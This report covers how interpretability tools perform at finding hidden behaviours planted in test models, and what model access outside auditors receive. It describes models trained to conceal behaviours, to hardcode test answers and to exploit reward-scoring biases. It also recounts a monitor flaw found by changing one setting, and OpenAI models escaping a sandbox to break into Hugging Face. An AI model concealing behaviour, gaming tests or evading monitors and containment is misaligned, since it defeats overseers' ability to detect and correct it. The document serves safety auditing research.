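A tool can run on a new model and reconstruct its activations accurately, yet miss the behaviour an auditor is looking for. To test for this, researchers hide a known behaviour in a model and check whether an auditor finds it. In such tests, tools that read a model's internals have helped with some models, made no difference with others and sometimes misled the auditor. How much they help depends on how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model. The two main benchmarks each draw their results from a single base model.

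### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model through training and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. They compare how often the auditor finds the behaviour with and without a particular tool. Researchers call these test models "model organisms".

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective in an earlier auditing game. But human auditors are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer, so newer games use AI agents, which can start afresh for every run.

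### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in many answers. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, the model may subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained the other on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional AI model had shown the behaviour, and it then played the part of that model. Many of the models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it, again in two ways. The milder method used examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter one, Kahneman-Tversky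 Optimization (KTO), also used confessions as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool. The scoring is generous because one correct guess out of ten counts as a success. It measures how often the auditor finds the behaviour, but not how often it raises false alarms.

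There were 13 configurations: chat alone, seven tools that work with outputs and five that use internals. These are some of the overall results:

| Added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
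| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model continue raw text outside a conversation, write what the user might say next, or finish an answer whose opening the auditor has chosen. In the bulk versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and collects the replies. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never used it.

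The five internal tools were an SAE, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering vector and the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens it points to. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted through | Concealment training | Average effect of the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
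| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | From 33.5% to 34.4% |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse than chat |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse than chat |

The average somewhat understates how well the better tools did. On the easiest models, in the first row, steering toward honesty scored 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Text completion in bulk found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those same models. On the hardest models, in the last row, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

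Internal tools helped with some behaviours and not others. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the document-trained version with milder concealment, the agent found this in one run of 16 using chat alone. It found it in eight runs with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, in 14 with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two bulk output tools. For the models that favoured Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 runs of 16, and the users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

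An agent doesn't always reach the right answer from the evidence a tool gives it. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected results, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than the best agents auditors could use now, so the benchmark may understate what both the internal tools and the output tools can do.

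### Better evidence or better questions

A tool that inspects a model's internals can appear to work when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and build a benchmark to remove it.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and a third were not trained to explain it. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of one tool on those cases, and had to predict the model's decisions on new cases.

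The design follows from a limit that Zhong and colleagues prove. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Adding W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what the explanation contains, I is zero and no auditor can gain from it. If I is 0.02 (in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

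| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No training in explaining | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

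When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. When it didn't, only gradient-based methods gave a reliable gain, of about 3 to 5 points. However, a simple program that was given only the ten decisions, and tried out rules consistent with them, scored 78.5% on the models with misleading explanations, almost the same as RelP. The program had an advantage, because the form of the rule was built into it.

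To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues also compared each tool's score for a fact with whether the hidden rule used that fact. Whether the rule used a fact accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which fact it was. The logit lens showed that the model was reading about, say, a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision. An auditor who sees "deception" in a tool's output likewise can't tell from that alone whether the concept affected the model's behaviour or was only something it was reading about.

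### The same behaviour in different models

Sheshadri and colleagues also planted their 14 behaviours in Qwen 3 14B, using the same data and methods. The Qwen models showed the behaviours and rarely confessed to them, so the same procedure for building test models can work on two developers' models. But the researchers compared the tools only on Llama and warn that other models may give different results, so the tools may rank differently on Qwen. Some of the tools, including the SAE and its feature labels, were also specific to Llama.

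Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) do compare two architectures, with a smaller set of test models, in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They made 61 models by using seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions with the same behaviour showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version. Otherwise a tool might do better on one version because the behaviour was stronger there.

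The researchers then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. The easiest and hardest versions of the same behaviour usually differed substantially. No ranking of the training methods held across behaviours, tools and architectures. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

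Two of their findings are worrying for audits of real models. Because OLMo's training data is public, the team could repeat a stage of its original post-training with the behaviour worked into the data. This is closer to how a behaviour would arise by accident, and it often made the behaviour harder to read than the usual method of adding further training at the end. The team also trained 96 models of one architecture on conversations written by models of the other, and the behaviours in those models were generally much harder to read. Developers also train some commercial models on other models' answers.

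All these models are small, with only about 1 billion weights. They still show that when a tool finds a planted behaviour in one model, an auditor can't take that as evidence that it would find the same behaviour in another model, or even in the same model after different training.

### Why planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones

Most test models learn their behaviour in a short burst of training on one topic. Minder and others found earlier that this training shifts the model's activations, even on unrelated text, in a direction that reveals the topic. A tool can therefore find the behaviour by looking in the activations for a concept unrelated to the text. A behaviour that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training may leave no such trace.

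Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which may make tools look worse than they are. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models. The models scored 85.7% of the base model's level on a test of chat quality, but scored only 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the base model's. Much of the loss disappeared after Wang and colleagues retrained them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of the *Lottery* models, it also worked better on those with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

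A planted behaviour can be easier or harder to see in a less damaged model. Wang and colleagues planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. The racial bias was more visible in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, while the gender bias was less visible in models that had kept more of their chat quality. Three internal tools helped auditors find the racial bias, but one of them, honesty steering, made the age bias harder to find. These are correlations, and the team does not show that restoring a model's abilities changes how visible a bias is.

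Their remedy is to check each test model for general ability and natural-looking output as well as for the planted behaviour. They also suggest averaging the trained model's weights with the base model's:

W = (1 − q) · W_base + q · W_trained.

In one example, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the behaviour just as strong and moved the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style back toward normal. At 0.6 and below, the behaviour became too weak to count. Wang and colleagues concede that their measures are only proxies for realism and that someone could optimize for them without making a model more realistic.

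The benchmarks' creators accept much of the criticism. Sheshadri and colleagues agree that their models may be easier to audit than models with natural faults. But they respond that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates a future model's faults, so a tool should be shown to work on models trained in many ways. Zhong and colleagues argue that a simple artificial test is still informative when tools fail it, because real audits are harder. The re-examination of their models weakens that argument, since some of the failure may come from damage that a real model wouldn't have.

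### Tests on behaviours that nobody planted

Another way around the problem is to study oddities that models already have. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an agent look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Its parameters were called "max" and "min" but didn't mean what those names suggest. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 answers.

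Experiments like this provide known answers without any planting. The researchers turned them into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour appeared. A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had moved the rate by at most 15. A second agent saw the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the agents achieved these AUROC scores:

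| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini perform considerably worse. The overall result was the same with Qwen3-8B. The finding is more credible because all four researchers had helped create activation oracles, and three had also worked on NLAs.

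The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. NLA descriptions stated the cause outright for only three of 479 true claims. In one case Gemma, asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied a default value from the settings of an unrelated tool. Without the NLA, the agent correctly predicted the effect of changing that default. With the NLA, it saw descriptions that mentioned famous streamers, concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

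Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones because the tool can pick out a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often visible in the conversation, and the auditor has to work out which of many details matters.

The test covers only behaviours whose cause an edited prompt can reveal, and an auditor with access to the model could simply run the edit. The agents could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering. Some claims may be impossible to predict from any evidence, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

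Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which these scores don't measure. To address this, Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain and described them, without the causes, to Claude models released before the NLA work. For every behaviour, the models named the right cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. So an auditor who has already noticed an odd behaviour may not need an NLA to guess its cause. The experiment doesn't cover an auditor who hasn't noticed anything yet, and Karvonen and colleagues agree that tools can be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations.

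### The case for internal tools

The strongest published results for internal tools concern evaluation awareness. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in automated test conversations. The team first removed conversations in which the scenario mentioned testing. It then used an activation verbalizer to describe the model's activations at the colon just before each reply, and a language model judged whether the description referred to an evaluation.

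In 83.0% of the replies there was no sign of awareness, and in 9.4% the signs were ambiguous. A chart in the card divides the remaining 7.6%:

| Where signs of awareness appeared | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Internals only | 6.5% |
| The model's text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The verbalizer found signs of test awareness in the model's internals for 6.8% of replies, while the text showed awareness in 1.1%. An auditor who read only the text would have missed most of the cases that the verbalizer flagged. But the verbalizer clearly flagged only about a quarter of the replies in which the model openly mentioned a test. The other replies need not be errors, because the verbalizer read a single point before each reply and the idea of a test may have arisen later. Even so, an auditor can't treat a negative reading as proof that a model is unaware.

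Nobody can directly observe what a model recognizes, so Anthropic checked the verbalizer's readings indirectly. The verbalizer flagged seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) of real coding work by Anthropic staff. This suggests few false alarms, though Anthropic notes that the rate might be higher in real conversations about more serious matters. Anthropic also built a separate probe from prompts that did or didn't mention a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so it provides little support for the overall percentage. Anthropic was more confident in the individual conversations that both methods flagged.

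In a steering experiment, Anthropic suppressed directions linked to evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly through cooperation with users' harmful requests. Steering with random directions had smaller effects or none. This indicates that something related to the directions influences behaviour, but it can't confirm the reading for any particular reply.

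The other well-known figure comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs of awareness of being tested 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. To get this figure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from the model's answers in each conversation and counted the conversation if at least one description referred to an evaluation. The 16% isn't comparable with the 6.5%, which comes from one token per reply in a different model.

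Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction:

- They compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged two of 50 internal coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test.
- They steered the model toward or away from evaluation awareness, and the readings followed on all six tests.
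- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader read the descriptions properly, but not that the descriptions were true. The team considers the readings useful for comparing tests or conditions, but not for estimating how often a model is really aware of being tested. A regulator could therefore ask whether awareness is higher in one test than in another, but a limit such as "no more than 5%" would have no fixed meaning across models. Such measurements are still relevant to newer models, since Anthropic again reported significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always state.

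NLAs have also succeeded in an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models during training. The model then learned to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could discover that the model was exploiting known scoring biases, even without access to its training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help agents do so.

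This is better evidence than the awareness rates that the tools can find something hidden, because the right answer was known. But the test covered only one planted behaviour in one model, and an NLA applied to a later layer didn't produce the crucial terms. When agents could search the documents that had introduced the biases, ordinary search did well and the NLA added nothing.

### How many planted cases it takes to qualify a tool

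To qualify a tool, an auditor would have to show that it rarely misses behaviours planted in the model under audit. If the auditor tests only a few cases, even a perfect record is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

Suppose a tool misses a share p of behaviours. The chance that it finds all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

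(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Planted cases, none missed | Upper bound on miss rate | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 56 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A tool that found all 14 hidden behaviours in a test could still miss almost one in five such behaviours. If it found all 56 in a larger test, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 5%, and a single miss would raise that bound to about 8%.

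These figures assume independent cases, but AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours. If a tool that finds one version of a behaviour always finds the other three, the 56 models provide no more evidence than 14 would, and the bound is 19%. If the versions are partly independent, the bound is between 19% and the figure for 56 independent cases. Running the auditor 16 times on each model shows how consistently it handles the same cases, but doesn't add new ones.

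Current tools often fail to find hidden behaviour. The best tool in AuditBench failed in 42% of all runs, and in about 13% of runs on the easiest kind of model.

The auditor also needs a new set of cases for each model to which the tool isn't known to transfer. If an auditor divides 56 cases equally among four developers' base models, each gets 14 cases and a bound of 19% on the miss rate. To show a miss rate below 5% on each of five base models, the auditor would need 59 cases per model, or 295 in all, without a single miss. Good evidence of transfer could reduce that number, but it would have to come from planted behaviours, because a shared tool can reconstruct ordinary activations well and still lose a rare one. The results from *The Model Organism Lottery* suggest that each set of cases should also include several training methods.

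An auditor would need a similar count of models without a planted behaviour, because a tool that flags every model never misses a planted one. Models with no quirks at all are hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Llama had quirks of its own before they planted anything, so an agent that reports one may be right even though the scoring counts it as wrong.

The calculation applies only to behaviours like the ones in the test. If natural behaviours leave weaker traces than planted ones, a tool could pass all 300 cases and still miss natural behaviours far more than 1% of the time. Planting the test behaviours also requires fine-tuning the developer's own model, so an auditor can't qualify a tool this way without white-box access or the developer's help.

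## What access auditors need and what they get

Testing a tool on a developer's model takes more access than using it. An auditor who already has a working probe needs only activations from one layer. An auditor who wants to check the probe against planted behaviours must also be able to fine-tune the model. Developers have usually given outside assessors neither kind of access. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some assessors work inside the company, but only one of OpenAI's four agreements explicitly covers the model's internals.

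### The least access each tool needs

| What the auditor wants to do | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Ask questions and run test sets | Text only |
| Choose how an answer opens, or have the model continue raw text | Text only, through an interface with these controls |
| Measure how likely a particular answer was | Log-probabilities |
| Apply a finished probe, SAE or verbalizer | Activations at the layer the tool was built for |
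| Fit a probe | Activations at several layers, on labelled texts |
| Train an SAE | Activations at one layer, for billions of tokens |
| Label an SAE's features | Activations on varied text, ideally the model's own training data |
| Use the logit lens | Activations and the model's output head |
| Use RelP, or attacks guided by gradients | Gradients |
| Steer | Permission to change activations while the model runs |
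| Train an NLA | A copy of the model to fine-tune |
| Qualify a tool on planted behaviours | Fine-tuning, then activations from the resulting models |
| Check whether the developer trained against a probe | Training records |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a possible next token. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who sees only text needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with log-probabilities can calculate the answer's probability from a single run by adding up the values for its tokens, but must already know the answer's wording.

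Adapters can lower the requirement. An auditor who borrows another model's NLA through an adapter needs only activations from the model under audit.

None of these uses requires the auditor to have a copy of the weights. In a comparison by Casper and colleagues, every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test that works with full white-box access also works when the auditor can't copy the weights.

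### The argument against black-box audits

An auditor who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without the filter, so the auditor needs to know where the refusal came from.

Casper and colleagues add that the results of output tests depend heavily on which inputs the auditor chooses. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Auditors can search for failures more efficiently with attacks guided by gradients than by guessing, so a model that withstands these attacks gives them stronger assurance. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that a model doesn't normally show.

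Google argued in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union on the draft AI Act, that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim also doesn't cover activations or gradients, which reveal more about a neural network than its source code does.

Later auditing games support only part of the case for white-box access. In AuditBench, the most successful tools used text alone, although they needed controls that an ordinary chat window lacks. The case is therefore stronger for attacks and fine-tuning than for today's tools for reading activations. It also supports a modest rule, proposed by Casper and colleagues, that auditors should always disclose their access and methods. If two auditors report finding nothing but only one could fine-tune the model, their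 reports are not equivalent evidence.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels for describing what an evaluator receives. The levels combine access to the model with information about it, such as its training data, its safeguards and the developer's own test results.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
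| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The access levels are designed to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. More access should reduce false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous capability. It can also reduce false positives, because evaluators can rerun tests and learn more about the context.

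Charnock and colleagues consider time separately. Some evaluators have had no access before release, and others have had more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor could train a few probes in that time, but would be unlikely to plant dozens of behaviours and test a tool on each.

AL2 is too broad for a mechanistic audit because "grey-box" covers very different kinds of access. One AL2 auditor might be able to fit a probe and qualify it on planted behaviours, while another could do neither. The levels are also based on the assumption that model access and information increase together, but an assessor inside a company may read confidential documents about a model and see only the text the model produces. An auditor would learn more from a contract that listed the permitted operations, as in the first table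 above, than from a level.

### Using internals without taking the weights

Security is the main reason developers give for restricting access. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to identify the risks more precisely. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts. Google, a developer with an interest in the answer, helped pay for the project.

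Hurel and colleagues list seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of the model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate each risk for six types of access, which range from sending queries to using model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. They then match the risks to technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is more useful than judging all white-box access dangerous, because reading activations from one layer and downloading the weights require different precautions.

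Four arrangements let an auditor use internals while the weights stay with the developer:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it can hide from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A research interface that returns activations | Weights and source code | Which model is really running, and any layer the interface leaves out |
| On-site work on company computers | Weights, activations and documents, which stay on the premises | Systems and staff outside the agreed scope |
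| A secure enclave | The developer's weights, and the auditor's test texts | Everything except the agreed result |
| Auditor-written code that the developer runs | Weights and raw activations | Intermediate results, and whether the developer changed the code |

A research interface lets an auditor send text over a network connection and receive activations, gradients or log-probabilities. It can still reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can work out a model's width, the number of values in each activation, from its log-probabilities. The model computes its scores for every possible next token from one activation. If it has 100,000 possible tokens and a width of 4,096, the lists of scores vary in only about 4,096 independent ways, and an evaluator with enough lists can count those ways. An interface that returns whole activations reveals the width directly.

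A limit on outgoing data can make stealing the weights impractical while leaving room for some audit tools. Take a hypothetical model with a trillion weights and a width of 16,384, which stores each number in two bytes. Each activation then takes up about 33 kilobytes. If the developer lets one gigabyte out per day:

| Data sent out | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 450 activations, as in Tsatsos's probes for one layer | 15 MB | 20 minutes |
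| 10,000 activations, enough for a basic adapter in Kim and colleagues' tests | 330 MB | 8 hours |
| 4 million activations, as in Ognev and colleagues' encoders and decoders | 131 GB | 4 months |
| The model's weights | 2 TB | 5.5 years |
| 8 billion activations, as for one Gemma Scope SAE | 262 TB | About 700 years |

Probes and small adapters fit easily within this limit. An auditor who wants a full-sized SAE would have to train it on the developer's machines, because the SAE's training data is over a hundred times as large as the model.

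In **on-site work**, the auditor uses the developer's computers in the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this can be safer than remote access, which exposes login credentials to the internet and relies on the auditor's security. The developer can supply the laptops, log what the auditors do and screen what they take away.

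Working on site also lets evaluators examine systems that a remote copy might not reproduce. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

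**Secure enclaves.** An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer can load a model into it and the auditor can load confidential test texts, and each receives only the results they agreed on. This would stop the developer from seeing the test texts and training a model to pass, which the other arrangements don't prevent. But Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

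An auditor can write a program, test it on a public model and send it to the developer to run. The developer has to inspect the program first, because malicious code could hide pieces of the weights in its output, but inspection also shows the developer what the auditor is looking for. The auditor needs some assurance that the developer ran the program unchanged on the right model. It can partly check this by including texts for which it already knows the correct result, but a developer that recognized those texts could handle them separately.

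### Running one auditor's code at several developers

The program that fits a probe could run unchanged at every developer if they all offered a common interface. The differences between models suggest what such an interface would have to specify:

- Layer names. "Layer 16" is halfway up a 32-layer model and a quarter of the way up a 64-layer one. A program could instead request the layer at 50% of the model's depth and name the exact point within it, such as after the feed-forward step. For hybrid-attention models, the interface would also have to report the type of layer.
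- Text positions. Each activation should come with the stretch of text it covers, since tokenizers divide text differently.
- Number formats. The interface should state the precision of the numbers, their order, and any rescaling.
- Operations. Reading, computing gradients, adding a steering vector and fine-tuning should each have a standard command, with a standard reply when the developer doesn't permit it.
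- Model identity. A digital fingerprint computed from the weights would change if anyone altered the model. An auditor could then tell when an old probe needs a new test.
- Logs. Each run should leave a record of the model's fingerprint, the input, the layer and any changes to the activations.

Developers would implement this differently under each arrangement. With a remote interface, they could build the rules into the format of requests and replies. On-site auditors would need the same software library on each company's machines. Enclaves and developer-run programs would also need a standard computing environment and a fixed format for results, since the auditor can't repair a program that fails. Logs in an enclave need particular care because a full record of the inputs would reveal the test texts.

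Naming layers by relative depth also lets a developer keep the number of layers secret. Hiding the width is harder, because the developer would itself have to run the probe and return only the scores.

The same approach could make the shared tools described earlier more acceptable to competing companies. Building a shared dictionary or activation space requires activations from several models on the same texts, and competing developers are unlikely to share theirs. But an auditor could bring a space built from public models to each developer, fit the adapter there and leave with only the results. No developer would see another's activations. However, nobody has tested how well a space built from small public models would represent a leading commercial model.

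### What developers had provided by mid-2026

Outside evaluators have gradually gained access to more models and more of their written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that models write before answering. Because chains of thought are text, this is still black-box access in the sense used here.

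In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version through a remote interface, along with raw chains of thought, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received includes no activations or gradients. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

Demand for closer inspection rose after an incident in July. During internal testing, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. In September the chief executives of Anthropic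 and OpenAI both promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes their access to internal tools as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

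If Anthropic's own risk assessors use activation verbalizers, SAEs or steering, METR's team may be able to use them too. The published descriptions don't list these tools, so it's unclear from them which internals the team can read or change.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Redactions about architecture could affect mechanistic audits in particular. Naming the layers an auditor examined, or the width of the activations, might disclose part of the architecture, but other auditors would need those details to repeat the work.

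The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but have to rely on METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

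### What OpenAI's four assessors may see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and two of the assessors published their own accounts.

| Assessor | Subject | Access to models and records | Access to internals |
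|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | None specified |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment | Not itemized | "Model internals", without further detail |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | None specified |
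| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts | None specified |

OpenAI wrote that Goodfire would send interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyze model internals. OpenAI did not specify in that passage which models or layers the researchers may examine, or whether they may compute gradients, steer the models or fine-tune them. Using its own platform should make Goodfire less dependent on OpenAI's tools. The arrangement could also show whether one company's software can run inside another's systems, which a common interface would require.

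Goodfire's work is nevertheless the least like an independent audit. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire also has commercial ties to the industry it would assess. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, backs Goodfire and that OpenAI considered buying it.

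The other assessors have more conventional outside roles but narrower access than OpenAI's promise suggested. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks on site are "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It takes no payment from OpenAI. It may study at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

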